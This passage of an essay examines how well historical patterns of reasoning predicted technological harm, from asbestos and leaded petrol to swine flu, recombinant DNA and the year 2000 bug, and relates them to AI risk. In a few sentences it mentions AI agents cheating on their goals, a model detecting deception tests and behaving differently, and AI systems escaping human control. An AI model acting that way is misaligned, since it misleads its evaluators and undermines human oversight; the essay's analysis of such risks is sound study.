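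A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's reactor safety study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it praised the method. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak. The study's list of possible accidents was therefore more useful than its overall risk estimate, though that estimate was still far closer to the reactor accident record than the shuttle managers' guess was to the shuttle's.

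### Patterns in the reasoning

The same few kinds of argument appear in these cases, and people use them about AI as well.

| Pattern | Case | What the argument left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a mechanism | Molina and Rowland on CFCs | Where ozone loss would appear first, and how fast |
| Analogy with a known hazard | Clark on leaded petrol | Whether people in the street would breathe in enough lead |
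| Attention to small early injuries | Deane and Murray on asbestos | How many other workers had the disease |
| "No evidence of harm" read as evidence of safety | Midgley's reply about lead in the streets | Whether anybody had looked |
| Trust in a short clean record | The shuttle's first 24 flights | Whether the record was long enough to show the danger |

Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with badly chosen purposes was an argument from mechanism. Such an argument is more convincing when people can test its steps separately, as chemists did with CFCs. So far, researchers have confirmed only the first step of Wiener's argument, that machines exploit badly set goals. People can also be right about a mechanism but wrong about how the harm will arrive, as with the ozone hole, which was more severe than forecast.

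Some analogies need more supporting evidence than others. Clark compared lead in petrol with lead in paint and factories. The poison and the organs it affected were the same, so the main open question was the dose. Comparing advanced AI with the humans who wiped out large animals leaves many more questions open.

Small failures matter most when the designers thought they wouldn't happen. NASA's managers saw the burned O-rings as proof that the seals could survive damage. A company that sees its AI agents cheat could make the same mistake by treating the cheating as safe because it hasn't yet done serious harm. The company would learn more by finding out why the agents cheat and by counting the runs in which they didn't, as the commission counted the undamaged seals.

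"No evidence of harm," like an empty incident record, is reassuring only if the search would have found the harm. Midgley had no data, and the Bureau of Mines tested too few animals and kept their cages clean. Similarly, testing an AI model for deception provides little evidence if the model can detect the test and behaves differently because of it.

The rule of three applies to AI tests too. If a model passes all 1,000 of its safety tests, its developers can be about 95% sure that it fails in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 similar cases. If people then give it a million such tasks a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 of them.

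## False alarms and how to test a pattern of reasoning

Lucy Deane, William Mansfield Clark, and Molina and Rowland all warned of harms that later occurred. But someone who warned against every new technology would have given more correct warnings than any of them, without helping anyone tell the dangerous technologies from the rest. To find out whether a way of reasoning predicts harm, you also have to count the times it led to a warning and no harm followed.

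Suppose, with invented numbers, that people introduce 200 technologies, of which 20 turn out to be seriously harmful. For some of the 200, somebody describes in advance a mechanism by which the harm could happen:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism-based warning | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| No such warning | 4 | 162 | 166 |

The likelihood ratio compares how often the warning appears in the two groups:

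(16/20) / (18/180) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

A warning is eight times as likely when harm follows as when it doesn't, so this way of reasoning is informative. Yet only 16 of the 34 warnings (47%) are right, because harmless technologies outnumber harmful ones nine to one. A warning raises the chance of harm from 10% to 47%, and the lack of one lowers it to 2.4%. The person who warned about all 200 technologies would be right about 20 of them but have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so those warnings would carry no information.

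By Bayes' rule, the 47% also depends on what share of technologies are harmful. If only 1% were, the same kind of warning would be right only 7.5% of the time.

Real records rarely cover every cell of the table. Histories of asbestos and leaded petrol belong in the top left cell, and critics of regulation have collected cases for the top right.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked the critics' cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Many of the alarms came from a single list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares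 of Recent Times*.

They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity didn't pose that risk. Deciding only to study the danger didn't count as acting. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at reviews by national bodies, and turned to individual journal articles only if there were no such reviews.

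Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, list all 88 cases. They fall into these groups:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Mercury in fish |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer, which leaves out other diseases |
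| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a crop disease called southern corn leaf blight. After the blight ruined much of the 1970 harvest, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971, but the disease did far less damage that year. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it carried a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused cancer in rats doesn't operate in people.

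The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the idea of such a count but objected to the team's method. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they sometimes treated a deliberately cautious assumption as the true value, or an ambiguous statistical association as a cause. These criteria could class even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why so few false alarms remained.

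Two of the 88 verdicts give Cox's argument some support. Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk because an official assessment found that it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although the same assessment found no known damage to most forests. A warning can therefore greatly exaggerate a danger and still count as correct. Hansen and Tickner also leave open whether the "cranberry scare" of 1959, over traces of a weedkiller, was a false alarm, though the sociologist Allan Mazur judged that it was.

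Hansen and his co-authors published a reply to Cox in the same year. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting involves judgement and that other researchers might get a different number. They say they made their criteria open so that anyone can repeat the sorting, and they remain confident that genuine regulatory false alarms are few. But that doesn't answer Cox's complaint about the criteria.

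The dispute leaves the share of false alarms uncertain. Regulators raised a false alarm in 4 of the 88 cases, or 5%, if every verdict is correct and none of the open cases turns out to be harmless. The share rises to 41% if all 32 open cases turn out to be harmless, and rises further with each "real" risk that Cox would reject.

The 11 unregulated cases also matter for testing reasoning rather than regulators, because reasoning can fail whether or not a government acts on it. In 1998, for example, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism on the basis of 12 children, and large studies found no link. Adding all 11 cases would raise the upper figure to 53%, although at least one of them, a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, did injure many women.

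None of these percentages measures how often precaution goes wrong in general, because critics chose the cases. Hansen and colleagues give evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but this evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that concern about false alarms isn't a reasonable argument against precaution.

### A list made before the verdicts were in

Mazur used a fairer sample. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies about technology, and a generation later Mazur went back to see how 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 had turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 (58%) were valid and 13 were not. With only 31 cases, the underlying rate could be from about 40% to 75%.

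Mazur also looked for features that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Heavily promoted warnings were about as likely to be true as the rest, so the likelihood ratio for heavy promotion, in the terms of the earlier example, was about 1. Mazur's results therefore don't support dismissing a danger because the media have hyped it.

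Lawless included only warnings that became public controversies, so his sample can't show how many harmful technologies drew no warning, or how many warnings that got little attention proved false.

### A false alarm that may have been a good decision

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The US had seen epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

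The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because a rare nerve disease was more common among the vaccinated. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

Ford's advisers had reasoned from analogy and from a very short record, since three epidemics are too few to establish a cycle. But the decision is easier to defend than the forecast. Hansen and Tickner report that the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. By the C/L rule, $135 million to prevent a repeat is worth paying if its probability is above

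0.135 / 3.9 ≈ 3.5%

This assumes that the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, and it leaves out the side effects. If the vaccine had prevented half the loss, the threshold would have been 7%. One member of the advisory committee suggested the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the suggestion.

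### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from that fusion might then set off more fusion in the surrounding air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalls checking the idea and finding it incredibly unlikely.

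The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Teller and two colleagues compared these rates in a secret 1946 report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even so, they calculated that the losses were always greater than the gains. The margin, which they called the safety factor, shrank at higher temperatures, and they warned that much larger bombs would need further analysis.

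Physicists made the missing measurements in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the measurements were needed.

In the 1970s another scientist, H. C. Dudley, claimed that the bomb's makers had gone ahead despite a chance of disaster of just under three in a million. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe replied that ignition was not a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible". Bethe was right about the physics. But when the first bomb went off in July 1945, the reassurance rested on a calculation made without the key measurements, and nine years later American weapons designers badly miscalculated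 the Castle Bravo test. The warning was a false alarm, and checking it before the explosion took only a few physicists' time.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to a National Academies account, this worried other scientists because *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and SV40 causes cancer in mice and hamsters. An escaped bacterium might conceivably have spread cancer among people.

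Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 a committee he chaired called for a pause in some kinds of recombinant DNA research, and scientists around the world observed the pause. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California recommended resuming the work under strict safety rules.

The people involved had little information. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that there was no obvious reference class, and that scientists often called the concerns "speculative". Some imagined what would happen if gut bacteria changed all over the world. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that the new organisms would compete poorly outside the laboratory and so posed no risk to the public.

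In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Maxine Singer looked back after twenty years. By then scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and biologists had learned that DNA moves between species in nature. The overwhelming view was that those who had seen no risk were right. Berg and Singer had both helped to organise the conference, so they were admitting that their own fears had been mistaken.

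The strict rules on recombinant DNA experiments were later loosened. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a provision for changing them as experience accumulated. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and some high schools were doing them, still without harm. Strict rules could have explained the earlier clean record, but the lack of harm after they were loosened is good evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe all along.

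Adding a gene can still make a virus more dangerous by accident. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus, which doesn't infect people, and the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. The scientists at Asilomar were wrong about the typical experiment, and the false alarm delayed research by a few months and led to rules that governments soon loosened.

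### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s many people expected failures on 1 January 2000 to spread from one system to another and do severe economic damage. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost at about $300 billion, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) puts it at up to $500 billion.

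John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the Y2K danger since 1998, argues that most of the money spent on it was wasted. The best evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. British and American experts had advised travellers to avoid such countries, but computers there kept working too.

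Quiggin also thinks people could have known this in advance. The Gartner Group, a consultancy that had done much to raise concern, estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as companies began to process dates in the following year, and 65% during 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999. Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of critical failures for 2000 was also zero, and that people should have switched to fixing faults as they appeared.

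That argument is good, but zero wasn't the only reasonable estimate. By the rule of three, seeing no failures is compatible with an expected number as high as 3. Scaling up by Gartner's shares gives

3 × 65/35 ≈ 5.6

So a cautious planner in late 1999 could still have allowed for several critical failures in 2000, but not for the collapse of civilisation.

Robin Guenier, who led a British campaign to prepare for the bug, compares the spending to fire insurance. In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier says that the real risk was always date errors in ordinary business systems, that many such errors did occur, and that organisations that had done nothing were lucky. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of American companies said the bug had already caused them some problem. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* mentions satellites that were out of action for hours and argues that such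 failures would have been big news in any other week.

The comparison between countries is also imperfect, because companies everywhere used software from the same large suppliers, and Italy may have benefited from repairs that Americans paid for. Some countries also depended less on computers. But it is hard to believe that luck and shared repairs protected nearly every unprepared country. The fault was real and some repairs were necessary, but the predicted collapse was probably never likely.

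### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, its descendants might consume all life on Earth, an outcome that people came to call "grey goo". Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36 doublings, so one machine would become

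2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the machines never run short of energy or materials. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines could not work, because atoms stick to whatever moves them. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories wouldn't need parts that could survive on their own. They concluded that nobody would build a runaway replicator by accident, though someone might build one deliberately.

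Nobody has built the machine Drexler described, so it is too early to count grey goo as either a false alarm or a real danger, though people sometimes list it among the scares that came to nothing. Anyone who expected the danger by 2000 was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't show whether such a machine would be dangerous.

### Why prevention can look like a false alarm

When people act on a correct warning and the precaution works, no disaster happens, just as when the warning was wrong. This can badly distort a count of false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are correct, people act on all 100, and the precautions prevent 36 of the 40 disasters. A critic who sees the four remaining disasters and counts the other 96 warnings as false alarms will report a false alarm rate of 96%, although the true rate is 60%.

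Ignored warnings distort the count in the opposite direction. If nobody acts, every correct warning ends in visible harm, and historians write about it.

Someone whose precaution did nothing can also make the prevention argument. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory in January 2000. The sceptics pointed to their correct predictions, and supporters of the repairs took credit for fixing the problem.

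Researchers can find out who is right in several ways. They can look at places that took no precautions, as Quiggin did with Italy. They can relax a precaution in stages and watch for harm, as biologists did with recombinant DNA. They can measure an early step in the mechanism, as chemists did with CFCs. It helps if the people who take the precaution say beforehand what they expect to happen where others don't take it.

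Some of these methods can be used for AI. If one developer trains its agents not to cheat and another doesn't, comparing the agents shows whether the training was needed. But if a precaution is meant to stop even one AI system from escaping human control anywhere in the world, there is no unprotected group for comparison, and relaxing the precaution to see what happens could cause the disaster.

### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

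Many warnings depend on a forecast that a technology will arrive. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had the list assessed in 2002, the judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field.

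A 2013 analysis by Shannon Fye and colleagues compared technology forecasts made by different methods. Forecasts were less accurate over longer time horizons. Quantitative trends were better for predicting when something would happen, while expert judgement was better for predicting whether it would happen. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too early as too late. So neither the mathematicians' milestones that AI reached decades ahead of schedule nor the predicted nanomachines that haven't appeared show that technology forecasts are generally biased in one direction.

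Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored political forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting border changes. Expertise can therefore improve long-range forecasts on some questions, but it's hard to know beforehand which ones.

The evidence is thin. Luke Muehlhauser, who searched for old long-range forecasts, concluded in 2019 that most were too vague to score and that few forecasters had given probabilities. These studies also mainly test predictions about whether something would happen, not whether a new technology would do harm, and skill at predicting inventions may not carry over to predicting their dangers.

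### Scoring the patterns

We can now compare the false alarms with the cases that produced the list of patterns. Two of the patterns lead people to call something safe, so "right" for those patterns means that the thing was safe.

| Pattern | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a mechanism | CFCs; minor faults from the year 2000 bug | Ignition of the atmosphere; cancer from recombinant DNA; collapse from the year 2000 bug |
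| Analogy with a known hazard | Leaded petrol | Swine flu in 1976; saccharin |
| Attention to small early injuries | Asbestos | The MMR vaccine |
| "No evidence of harm" read as safety | No case here | Leaded petrol |
| Trust in a short clean record | Quiggin's argument from 1999 | The space shuttle |

The table can't give success rates, because another writer could easily choose cases that made any of the patterns look better or worse. The choice of cases also explains the empty cell. People must often have been right when they said there was no evidence of harm, but hardly anyone writes the history of a harmless product that nobody worried about.

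The table does show that none of the four patterns with entries on both sides is reliable by itself. Molina and Rowland had a mechanism, as did Teller, and their warnings looked equally alarming at first. People told them apart by checking the steps. The clean records also differed in how much evidence they provided. By Gartner's estimate, a third of the year 2000 failures should have occurred in 1999, so their absence was evidence against the warning, whereas 24 shuttle flights would probably have been uneventful even at the engineers' estimate of the risk.

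None of the five patterns has a usable likelihood ratio, because nobody has counted how often each appeared among harmless technologies. This lack of data is worst for long chains of reasoning about a permanent disaster from a technology that doesn't exist yet, which is the kind of argument at the centre of the debate about AI catastrophe. The closest case is the grey goo warning, which has been neither confirmed nor refuted. There is therefore no track record to support either sceptics who say that such warnings always fail or worriers who say that they deserve special trust.

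Researchers could build a better test for ordinary harms. They would need a list of technologies compiled before the outcomes were known, like Lawless's list of controversies, but including technologies that caused no controversy. People who didn't know the outcomes would then label the arguments made about each technology. The list would have to be long, because if it contained only five harmful technologies and four had drawn a mechanism-based warning, the true share of harmful technologies that draw such warnings could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.
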